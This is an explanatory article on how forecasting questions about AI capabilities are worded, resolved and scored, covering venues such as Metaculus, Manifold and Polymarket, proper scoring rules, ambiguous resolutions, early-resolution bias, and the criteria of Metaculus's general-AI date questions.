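# How Forecasting Questions About AI Capabilities Are Written and Resolved

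## How forecasting questions about AI are written, settled and scored

A forecasting question is a question about a future fact, published with rules for deciding the answer. "Will AI transform mathematics?" doesn't qualify, because two people could watch the same events and give opposite answers. The title of a Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, comes much closer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare AI systems, and FrontierMath's tasks are hard mathematics problems. On Metaculus, 293 forecasters made predictions, and the answer was No.

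The *resolution* of a question is the official decision on how it turned out. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for making that decision, including any fine print. The *resolution source* is the document, leaderboard or organization whose report settles the question, and the *judge* is the administrator, panel or, sometimes, software that applies the criteria to the facts. A forecast predicts the outcome as the criteria define it, which can differ considerably from what the question's headline suggests.

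### One question, start to finish

*What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), a question on the free forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is a good example because its whole record is public and short. The ARC Prize is a competition on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning on which people had collectively scored 100% and AI systems had scored far lower. The question opened on 18 July 2025, and the possible answers were six named AI companies and "Another organization".

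The resolution source was the ARC-AGI-2 column of the organisers' leaderboard. Most of the remaining text dealt with possible complications. A disqualified model would not count, unless it was disqualified only because its makers had declined the winner's licensing obligations. If the organisers postponed their deadline, the closing date would move with it. A tie would go to the model with the lower cost per task, and a further tie to whichever organisation stood higher in the list of answers. That last rule is arbitrary, but this doesn't matter because it helps ensure that every outcome the writers could think of leads to exactly one answer.

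Forecasting closed at the start of November. By then 23 people had made 60 forecasts, a low number for the site, and the crowd gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28% and Google 17%. The correct answer was "Another organization". Some people may have favored OpenAI because they pictured a race between the big laboratories and overlooked the references to a contest with its own entry rules. The available record isn't enough to tell, but this kind of mismatch between a question's headline and its fine print makes forecasts hard to interpret afterwards.

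### Where people forecast, and what the crowd's number means

On Metaculus, users enter probabilities directly and earn points for accuracy. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, the first using play money and the other two real money. Forecasts are also collected in one-off surveys. In one that the group AI Digest ran around the turn of 2025, 421 people predicted the coming year's AI benchmark scores, company revenues and public attitudes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped analyse the accuracy of their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care.

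Each venue combines its forecasters' predictions into an aggregate forecast, which is a single number or distribution. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people say 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%. If the person who said 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts. For a numerical question, the aggregate is a distribution. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), about the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, 14 forecasters produced a median of 64.6%, with half of the probability between 50.6% and 75.1%.

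A market price instead weights opinions by the money behind them. A Yes contract on Kalshi pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At one point, a Yes contract in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, about the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, cost 30 cents. Someone who believed the true chance was 50% could buy at that price and expect to gain 20 cents on average, and such buying pushes the price up. So people read the price as a probability of roughly 30%. They can trust these prices too much. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that Polymarket and Kalshi had acquired a near-infallible reputation before both got a Democratic primary wrong in August 2026. One miss is weak evidence about a market's general accuracy, since events priced at 90% should fail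 to happen one time in ten.

### Scoring

A *proper* scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best average score by stating their actual beliefs. The obvious rule, which awards the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. The honest forecast for rolling a six is about 17%, which scores 0.72 on average under that rule, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The two most widely used scoring rules are both proper.

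The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is No. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

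The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the question resolves Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it resolves No.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most near certainty. Wrong forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic rule for this reason, because it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events. It rescales the log score so that a 50% forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. On that scale, an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect to score +28 by reporting 80%, but only +21 by reporting 90%.

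For a question with several options, the version of the Brier score in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of the scoringrules software library, adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome across all the options. Lower scores are better. By that method, the final crowd forecast on the ARC Prize question scores about 0.65. Spreading the probability evenly over the seven answers would have scored 0.86, so the crowd did better than an uninformed guess, though not by a great deal.

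Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole scheduled life of a question, and if the question resolves early, it counts the remaining days as zeros. This discourages forecasts that don't reflect what people believe, though it often annoys those who were right. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Without the zeros, forecasters could improve their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, whatever they believed.

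### The possible rulings

A yes-or-no question normally resolves as Yes or No. A question about a quantity or a date resolves as a value, or as outside the range offered. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the informatics olympiad, and that question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier than the community had estimated. Manifold also allows a market to resolve at a percentage. The criteria for Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* let the author resolve the market at their own degree of belief.

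Metaculus has two ways to close a question without scoring anyone's forecasts. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when what happened is unclear, for instance because reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. It annuls a question when what happened is clear enough but the question is not, either because the criteria didn't cover that outcome or because a key assumption failed. It also annuls a forecast conditional on a law passing if the law does not pass. Before April 2023 the site used "Ambiguous" for all of these cases, and many people still use the word whenever the criteria give no clear answer.

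### The letter of the criteria and the intent behind them

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for a gold medal. Two Manifold questions about whether an AI would win gold resolved differently, and both rulings were correct because the questions set different conditions. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved Yes for mathematics. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved No because its author had required a system that outsiders could run.

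Polymarket's version is more troubling. According to the text reproduced on the market-data site Struct, the market would resolve Yes if "any AI" won a gold medal by the end of 2025. The text then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, which are contests with their own conditions. The last recorded trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, so traders considered No practically certain even though two laboratories had reported gold-level scores months earlier.

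Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a public disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its description includes Yudkowsky's complaint about the Grand Challenge, a contest that required entrants to release their AI as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could produce a No even if the technical capability existed.

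Forecasters have argued about such cases for years. David Manheim's forum post *Systematizing Epistemics* borrows a distinction from accounting, where American standards are meant to have a rule for every eventuality, while international ones rely on general principles and leave more to judgment. Rules are predictable and suit situations in which nobody trusts the person deciding, but new circumstances open loopholes in them. Manheim points out that forecasters want clear rules because their scores depend on them, while readers and sponsors want an answer to the question they meant to ask. For example, a question about how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020 can become a forecast of how fast governments rolled out tests.

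One commenter replied that uncertainty about how a judge will rule can do more harm than the occasional silly result. The commenter had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it seemed to change the criteria in the middle of a US election market. They also doubted that flexible judging could work beyond a small group of like-minded people, because wording that is clear to one reader is unclear to another. In response, Manheim narrowed the claim to say that intent should decide only when the wording is ambiguous. That rule is sensible, but people can still disagree about whether the wording is clear, which was the commenter's point.

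Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract" and follows the written text whenever it can. But if a resolution source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the administrators will by default look for a functional equivalent, which requires a judgment about the question's intent. A question writer can override this default with a successor clause, which states what replaces the source if it changes or disappears. Manheim warns that unambiguous clauses can still do harm. For example, "If the data is discontinued, use the last published value" is clear, but it may settle the question on a number that everyone knows is out of date.

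### Three faults

Three faults account for much of the trouble with AI questions, and each can distort the aggregate forecast long before anyone makes a ruling.

Ambiguous wording is a familiar problem. Given the hypothetical question "Will an AI pass a university physics course by June 2028?", careful readers could defend either answer if a model did well on the written exam but never did the lab work that counts for a third of the grade. In a real case, a Manifold market on events in 2026 included the outcome "continual learning", described in the criteria as remembering facts or skills over a long period "like a human". A trader complained of having no way to tell when a model had achieved it.

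A superseded criterion refers to a test, scale or framework that has since been replaced or abandoned. Suppose a question is about the first model to score 90% on version 2 of a coding benchmark. A year later, the maintainers publish version 3 and stop running new models on version 2. The question's wording is still clear, but no new version 2 scores will arrive. Whoever resolves the question must decide whether a version 3 score counts and whether the lack of new version 2 scores means the answer is No.

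An already-resolved question is one that is still collecting forecasts although its criteria have been met. Suppose a site opens the question "When will a commercial publisher first accept a novel written by an AI?" in 2027, but a small press accepted one in 2025 with little publicity. Forecasters would keep giving dates in the 2030s for something that had already happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, unaware that Facebook already had, and resolved the question as Ambiguous.

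Questions about elections or oil prices can have these faults too, but questions about AI are unusually prone to them. One reason is that questions can stay open far longer than benchmarks stay useful. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is due to stay open until 2100. Benchmarks rarely last more than a few years, because once every leading model scores near the top, the test no longer separates them and researchers move on to a harder one. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a second version. Companies also change. The same Manifold market on 2026 listed a stock market flotation of xAI, an AI company that then merged with the rocket maker SpaceX, and the market's author had to announce that a SpaceX flotation would count.

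Another reason is that laboratories report many of their own scores. A laboratory chooses when to publish and which harness to use, meaning the software, tools and limits within which a model takes the test. On the FrontierMath question, forecasters listed a ban on tool use among the reasons to expect a No. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that the 2025 olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions, whereas OpenAI evaluated its model itself. If a question's criteria say only "an AI wins gold", the judge has to decide whether both announcements count. A result that first appears deep in a technical report can also meet a question's criteria well before anyone on the forecasting site notices.

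"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) roughly means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but researchers disagree about which work, how well it must do it, and whether it needs a robot body. A forecasting question that leaves the term undefined is therefore ambiguous. Question writers can make it precise by defining AGI through particular tests, but those tests may no longer be in use when the question is resolved.

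## What a forecast means when its question may not settle cleanly

If a benchmark's maintainers might retire it before a question's deadline, a forecaster has to allow for an unclear outcome as well as for Yes and No. The right number to enter depends on how the site handles unclear outcomes, so two forecasters with the same beliefs can be right to enter different numbers on different sites.

### One set of beliefs, three prices

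*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) says that essentially all empirical work on prediction markets relies on reading a market price as the probability of Yes. This reading does not account for the possibility that the outcome will be unclear.

To make room, let *y* be the probability of a Yes ruling and *a* the probability of an unclear outcome, which leaves 1 − *y* − *a* for No. Let *r* be whatever a YES share pays when the outcome is unclear. For a buyer who is neutral about risk, the fair price is the expected payout,

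price = *y* + *a* × *r*

and the site's rules determine *r*. If unclear outcomes default to No, *r* is zero and the price is just *y*.

If unclear outcomes pay half, the price is *y* + *a*/2. Polymarket works this way. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists Polymarket's ordinary final values as Yes, No and an "unknown" that splits the dollar evenly. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for an early blockchain market, generalizes this rule so that an invalid market pays the same amount on every possible outcome. On a question with seven answers, each share would get a seventh.

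Manifold instead reverses the trades when a market resolves as N/A, so *r* is the price the buyer originally paid. Substituting the price for *r* gives price = *y* + *a* × price, so price = *y*/(1 − *a*).

| When the outcome is unclear | Fair price of YES | *y* = 0.20, *a* = 0.50 | *y* = 0.20, *a* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders get their money back | *y*/(1 − *a*) | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| YES and NO shares each pay half | *y* + *a*/2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
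| The question defaults to No | *y* | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule for unclear outcomes moves the price by only a cent or two when the chance of one is 4%, but when the chance is 50%, the same beliefs produce prices of 40, 45 or 20 cents, depending on the rule.

Readers mostly want to know how likely the underlying event is, even if the criteria can't settle whether it happened. If the criteria are equally likely to fail whether or not the event happens, the clear cases are a fair sample of all cases, and the chance of the event is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. The refund price equals that chance, the half-payout price is closer to 50%, and the price under a default to No is half of it.

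Often, though, the criteria are more likely to fail under one outcome than the other. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay posted on Manifold, describes a hypothetical person who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all their money on YES. When no aliens come, the creator starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and then offers everyone a refund. If the true chance of aliens is 1% and the creator would get away with this nine times in ten, the market resolves Yes 1% of the time, No 9.9% of the time, and otherwise N/A, so the fair price is about 9 cents instead of 1.

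AI questions can have this problem without anyone cheating. If a laboratory publishes only its successes, and the judge cancels questions for lack of data, most of the cancelled questions would have resolved No.

Refunds tempt traders as well. A commenter on the essay describes people who notice an ambiguity, say nothing, and buy whichever side pays more, planning to demand an N/A if the ruling goes against them. When a question resolves N/A, Manifold reverses every trade, which also takes back the profits of people who sold long before the ruling. So even traders who never meant to hold their shares to the end have to consider *a*.

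A market could price *a* openly. *Will Manifold implement N/A shares by EOY 2025?* describes a proposal to let users buy shares that pay out if the market resolves N/A, without reversing earlier trades. In its example, YES, NO and N/A shares would cost 20, 30 and 50 cents, so a reader could see how likely the market considers each outcome.

Money in a real market is tied up until settlement. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that prices are therefore discounted probabilities, and that this discount accounts for a substantial share of the apparent error in long-horizon markets. If a dollar at settlement is worth 95 cents today, the three prices fall to about 36, 43 and 19 cents. The refund price falls furthest in proportion because the refund arrives late too.

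*y* can also be read as the probability of a Yes *ruling*. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that where token holders vote on disputed outcomes, as on Polymarket, a price mixes beliefs about the event with expectations about the vote. Someone who sees only the price can't separate the two.

### Scores have the same effect

Moving from money to points doesn't avoid the problem. Metaculus's practice of leaving ambiguous and annulled questions unscored works like a refund. A forecaster who reports *p* expects a Brier score of

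*y*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *y* − *a*)*p*²

because the unclear cases add nothing. This is lowest at *p* = *y*/(1 − *a*), exactly the refund price, and the logarithmic score has its best point in the same place. So a forecaster who sees only a 20% chance of a Yes ruling should enter 40% if half the possible outcomes are unclear.

The 40% is an honest estimate of the chance of a Yes if the question resolves clearly. But as an estimate of the overall chance that Metaculus will announce a Yes, it is too high by a factor of two.

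Researchers usually test forecasts under the same condition, counting only questions that resolved clearly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which studies forecasting errors by AI models, dropped ambiguous resolutions from its Metaculus data and kept 568 questions. This is fair to the forecasters, whose incentives also depended on a clear resolution, but the remaining data can't show whether anyone foresaw which questions would resolve ambiguously.

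The worst case is a question that cannot in practice resolve No, such as whether a laboratory has ever secretly trained a model on a benchmark's answers. A leak could prove that it had, but hardly anything could prove that it hadn't, so the question would realistically either resolve Yes or be annulled. The probability of No, 1 − *y* − *a*, is then zero, so *y*/(1 − *a*) equals 1 and the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the misconduct is. Metaculus lists this kind of imbalance among its reasons for annulling questions.

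Judges also get clear cases wrong. If an event has probability *p* and a judge reverses the correct answer with probability *η*, the question resolves Yes with probability *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*. With an error rate of 5%, someone certain that the event will happen should report 95%.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how wrong resolutions can penalize forecasters who ignore them. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fraction *η* of questions is resolved wrongly, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a better log score by keeping every forecast between 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) and 1 minus that value. For a 5% error rate, that means staying between 9% and 91%. Such a rate is not an unreasonable assumption, since earlier work by some of the same researchers found errors of 1–5% when a system based on the AI search tool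 Perplexity resolved the questions. With such errors, the log score remains proper for predicting the ruling, but it no longer rewards forecasters for reporting the true probability of the event.

### When some forecasters already know

Suppose a question is still open although a technical report met its criteria last month. Sixty forecasters haven't heard about the report and say 30%, while forty have read it and say 99%, leaving 1% for an unexpected ruling. The mean is 57.6%, which none of them believes. The median is 30%, the same as it would be without the forty who read the report.

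If ten more people read the report, the median jumps to 64.5%, and one more takes it to 99%. On a chart this looks like a major new development in AI, but the news is a month old and the only change is that eleven more forecasters have read it. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, its median would probably jump sooner, provided the informed forecasters had updated recently. A market should adjust even sooner, since one person who knows the answer can keep buying, as long as that person trusts the judge to notice the report.

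Questions whose answers are already known also make a track record look better than it is. Suppose a crowd has an average Brier score of 0.20 on 80 live questions, and an analyst adds 20 questions whose answers are already public, on which the crowd's error is close to zero. The average falls to about (80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0)/100 = 0.16, a 20% improvement, even though the crowd is no better at predicting. The same thing can happen within one question if the analyst includes the days between the event and the official ruling, when forecasts are near 0% or 100% because everybody has seen the news.

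*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, guards against this by removing resolved and invalid questions every night before drawing a new set. A smaller problem remains because, until a forecasting site resolves a question, the benchmark scores each model against the site's crowd forecast from the day before. That forecast is usually a reasonable stand-in, but if it were the 30% median above, a model that had found the technical report and forecast 99% would get a provisional score of 0.48, while a model that copied the crowd would get a perfect zero. The official ruling eventually corrects both scores.

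An average Brier score depends heavily on the mix of questions, even when none of them has a known answer. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions of each kind. Someone who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. Someone who scores 0.15 on the coin flips but has no insight into the rare events averages about 0.10, and appears to be the better forecaster.

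Easy Noes also raise Polymarket's accuracy figures. In March 2025 the company reported that, a month before resolution, its prices were on the correct side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets had resolved No, so always predicting No would have scored 74%. When the paper examined only events that did happen, it found that prices one day before the first public report were on the correct side for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group.

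### Early results are nearly all Yes

Many questions about AI have the form "Will this happen by 31 December?" Like the Moon-landing question, these can resolve Yes early but can usually resolve No only at the deadline. If 100 such questions each have a 30% chance of Yes, spread evenly over the year, about 15 will have resolved by midyear, all Yes.

An analyst who downloads the 15 of 100 questions that have resolved by July sees forecasts of 30% and a Yes rate of 100%, and concludes that the forecasters badly underestimated AI. Their Brier score on those 15 is 0.49. By January all 100 have resolved, 30 Yes and 70 No, and the score is 0.21, which is what a calibrated 30% forecast should earn. Someone who had said 90% on every question would have looked much better in July, with a score of 0.01, and much worse in January, with 0.57. Since 15 of the 85 questions still open at midyear resolve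 Yes, the correct forecast for them at that point is about 18%.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every checkpoint before the last deadline, even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low.

Lehmann then looked for the effect in 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 (1.7%) had resolved early, with deadlines still in the future. Including even these few raised the observed frequency of Yes at a given forecast by a modest 1.47 percentage points. The share of such questions could easily be much larger in a collection of AI questions with deadlines in the 2030s and beyond.

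To correct for this bias, an analyst can select questions by their *scheduled* date and leave out any whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. Lehmann notes that Metaculus already adjusts for the bias in its public track record. For long-running questions, this method can mean waiting decades. Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for each period from the start, so that an analyst can score the forecast up to today without waiting for the rest.

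In tests of AI forecasters, the rule for selecting questions can also reveal answers to the model. Researchers often *backtest* a model by giving it only information from before some past date and asking about events since then. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be Yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet grade the reply. In one published dataset of questions resolved by January 2024, Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have been included if the answer was Yes.

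At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another. The proposed fix is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. In the forum of *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasting systems, one entrant wrote that leaning towards Yes long before a question's deadline could earn a very high score. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal on true-or-false questions.

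Questions written from old news articles still have the bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One such dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news, and it answered the yes-or-no ones with over 80% accuracy. They conclude that the evaluations can't rule out that these flaws inflated results, but they don't claim to have proved it for any particular model.

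Later work has mostly tried to measure the leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, estimated that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. Deliberately harsh corrections for this hardly changed the system's scores. That is reassuring about search in one system, but it doesn't address early resolution, since a model can infer the answer from the deadline without searching. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the general quantity to measure as the gap between a model's measured error on past questions and the error it would have made using only legitimate information.

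*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) set 1 July 2026 as its forecast date and had a separate AI reviewer check that its 254 AI-written questions were still open then. It also took 33 questions from Polymarket markets that were open on that date and had resolved by mid-September. As worded, that rule would include a market with a December deadline if the event happened in August, but exclude it if the event hadn't happened by mid-September. Experts made the final selection and may have caught such cases. The ForecastBench questions that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) drew from public datasets avoid this problem because they come due after exactly 7, 30 or 90 days, whatever happens in between.

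Early resolution can also lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a proper scoring rule stops being proper if forecasters prefer earlier rewards and receive them as soon as the event happens. An early Yes brings the reward sooner, so forecasters give it more weight. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 30%, including a 15% chance that it happens early, and values early rewards 20% more than late ones. By their formula, the best report under the Brier score is (0.30 + 0.15 × 0.2)/(1 + 0.15 × 0.2), or about 32%. They found strong evidence of this effect in data from a Metaculus tournament, and concluded that existing forecasts of unscheduled events probably overstate the chance of an early date. Analysts can remove Lehmann's selection bias by filtering, but they can't recover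 forecasters' actual beliefs that way.

### Dates that have already passed

When a question is about a date, forecasters spread their probability over possible dates. If the event hasn't happened, forecasts that nobody has updated still have probability on dates that have already passed. This matters most for questions that stay open for years, such as Metaculus's question on the arrival of AGI.

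If the event definitely hasn't happened, the correction is mechanical. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability the old forecast gave to dates up to *t*, and suppose 25% of it lies in the past. Remove that part and rescale the rest, so that the new probability of the event by date *t* is

(*F*(*t*) − 0.25)/0.75

This reaches one half when *F*(*t*) = 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, so the new median is the old 62.5th percentile. For example, a forecast might have put 25% of its probability before 2027, its median at the end of 2030 and its 62.5th percentile at the end of 2033. Anyone who still quotes 2030 in January 2027 is giving a median three years earlier than the one the forecast now implies.

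More generally, if the dates that held a share *m* of the forecast's probability have passed without the event, the conditional median is the date at which the original cumulative probability *F* reaches (1 + *m*)/2. If *m* is 25%, that level is 62.5%. A forecast that gave a 40% chance to "never" doesn't reach it, because its *F* stops at 60%, so its conditional median is "never".

When several forecasts are combined, correcting them for dates that have passed before averaging can produce a different median from correcting afterwards, though either order is defensible. Suppose one forecaster put half their probability on dates that have now passed and another put none there. Correcting each forecast first gives the two equal weight. Averaging first gives the second forecaster twice the weight of the first, which penalizes the first for expecting the event too soon.

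The same calculation works when a site lists one event under several deadlines. Fan and colleagues call such a set a deadline ladder and treat it as a single forecast of the date. On 21 February 2026, Polymarket's contracts on a US strike on Iran cost 20 cents for a deadline of 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December. The December price is roughly the chance of a strike that year. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives a 27% chance that a strike, if it came that year, would come by the end of February. Someone who saw only the 20-cent contract could have concluded that traders thought a strike was unlikely.

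The strike came on 28 February. If the month had ended without one, forecasts of 20% by the end of February and 63% by 31 March would have implied a (0.63 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 54%, chance of a strike by 31 March. For dates between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely on each day.

However, a forecaster who suspects that an overlooked result has already met the criteria should keep some probability on past dates. On questions about when something will happen, Metaculus resolves to the date the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive much later.

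How much probability a forecaster should keep on past dates depends on how likely people were to notice the event. If a forecast again has 25% on past dates, and there was an 80% chance that someone would have spotted the event by now, the lack of any report removes four fifths of that 25%. This leaves 5 points on past dates and 75 on future ones. After rescaling, about 6% stays on past dates, and the median moves to the old 60th percentile instead of the 62.5th, where it would be if no past probability remained. If the criteria use the date of an official announcement, none should remain, because everyone can see that there hasn't been one. A chart of the aggregate can't show whether its past probability comes from careful forecasters who expect backdating or from people who stopped visiting the site in 2024.

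### Letter and intent in one median

These corrections assume that the forecasters are all answering the same question, but often they aren't. Some predict the event in the question's title, while others predict whether the resolution criteria will be met.

Let *e* be the chance that the event the headline suggests will happen, and *s* the chance that it meets the criteria if it does. If we ignore cases where the question resolves Yes without the event, the chance of a Yes ruling is *e* × *s*. A forecaster might think an AI has an 80% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at an olympiad, but only a 10% chance of meeting a contest's entry rules if it does. That forecaster should say 80% if answering the question as intended and 8% if answering it as written.

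Suppose 100 people all hold those beliefs. If 55 answer the question as literally written and 45 answer it as intended, the median forecast is 8% and the mean is about 40%. If six people switch from the literal reading to the intended one, the median rises to 80%, even though all 100 still hold the same beliefs about AI.

The problem predates today's AI questions. *Augur* describes a contract on the betting site TradeSports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. North Korea did so on 5 July 2006, and many US government sources confirmed it, but the contract required confirmation from the Department of Defense, which never came. Before the launch, the contract's price could have reflected traders' beliefs about whether North Korea would launch a missile or whether the Department would confirm it.

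Two clusters of forecasts can be a clue that some forecasters are predicting the event and others the ruling, but ordinary disagreement also produces clusters. Asking separately for the chance of the event and the chance of a Yes ruling would be more informative. When a survey question is resolved by a later panel's vote, it is at least clear that the forecast is about a ruling.

Scoring can't distinguish differences in interpretation from differences in forecasting skill. Metaculus acknowledges that when careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. If the olympiad question resolves No, the people who said 8% get a Brier score of 0.006 and the people who said 80% get 0.64. A leaderboard would rank the first group as far better forecasters, although both groups expected the same thing from AI.

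## Metaculus's questions on the date of general AI, 2020 to 2026

Two Metaculus questions show how much a question's title can differ from its criteria. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when someone would devise, test and publicly announce such a system. Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked the same thing without the word "weakly". The two questions have attracted about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and people often quote their medians as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Both were still open in the latest record from 2026.

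### Four tests and one system

A copy of the older question, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four things that the system must be able to do:

- "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type" needed to win silver in the Loebner Prize contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
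- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

One "unified" system has to do all four, which rules out a bundle of separate specialist programs behind a single interface. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

The criteria describe these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. An early version of the text called any system that met the four conditions "an artificial general intelligence", and the word "weakly" was added later. The change was sensible, but the label still suggests much more than the ability to pass an exam, hold a chat and play a video game.

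### A Turing test from a discontinued contest

The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. According to the forum essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep testing it.

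According to the essay, the 2018 finals had four judges, four chatbots and four people. In each of the four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one person. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver. Mitsuku, the chatbot that won bronze that year, fell far short of this.

"Reliably" is an odd requirement for such a small contest, because even a bot that imitated people perfectly would fail almost one contest in three. The judges could only guess, so each would have a 50% chance of mistaking the bot for the human, and the chance that at least two of the four did so would be 11/16, or 69%. The criteria don't say how many contests a system must enter, or how many it may lose.

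The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, in a format without judges. The AGI question can still resolve because the words "of the type" allow a similar test staged by somebody else. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the contest itself. It opened about two years after the final contest, when the medal was no longer offered, and its five forecasters produced a median date of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous about a month after it opened. Under the distinction between ambiguous resolution and annulment that the site adopted in 2023, annulment would probably fit better, because the facts were clear and the question's premise had failed.

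Metaculus's administrators have filled in some details missing from the AGI question. They noted that the chatbots in old Loebner transcripts had to answer Winograd questions, and concluded that the question's Turing test condition means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

The best-known evidence that AI has met the condition falls short. A trader on Manifold cited a study in which participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. If each of four Loebner judges had an independent 73% chance of being wrong, the model would fool at least two of them in 94% of contests. But the study's tests lasted only five minutes, according to another comment on the same market. A judge with 25 minutes has far more opportunities to catch a mistake, so the rate would probably be lower.

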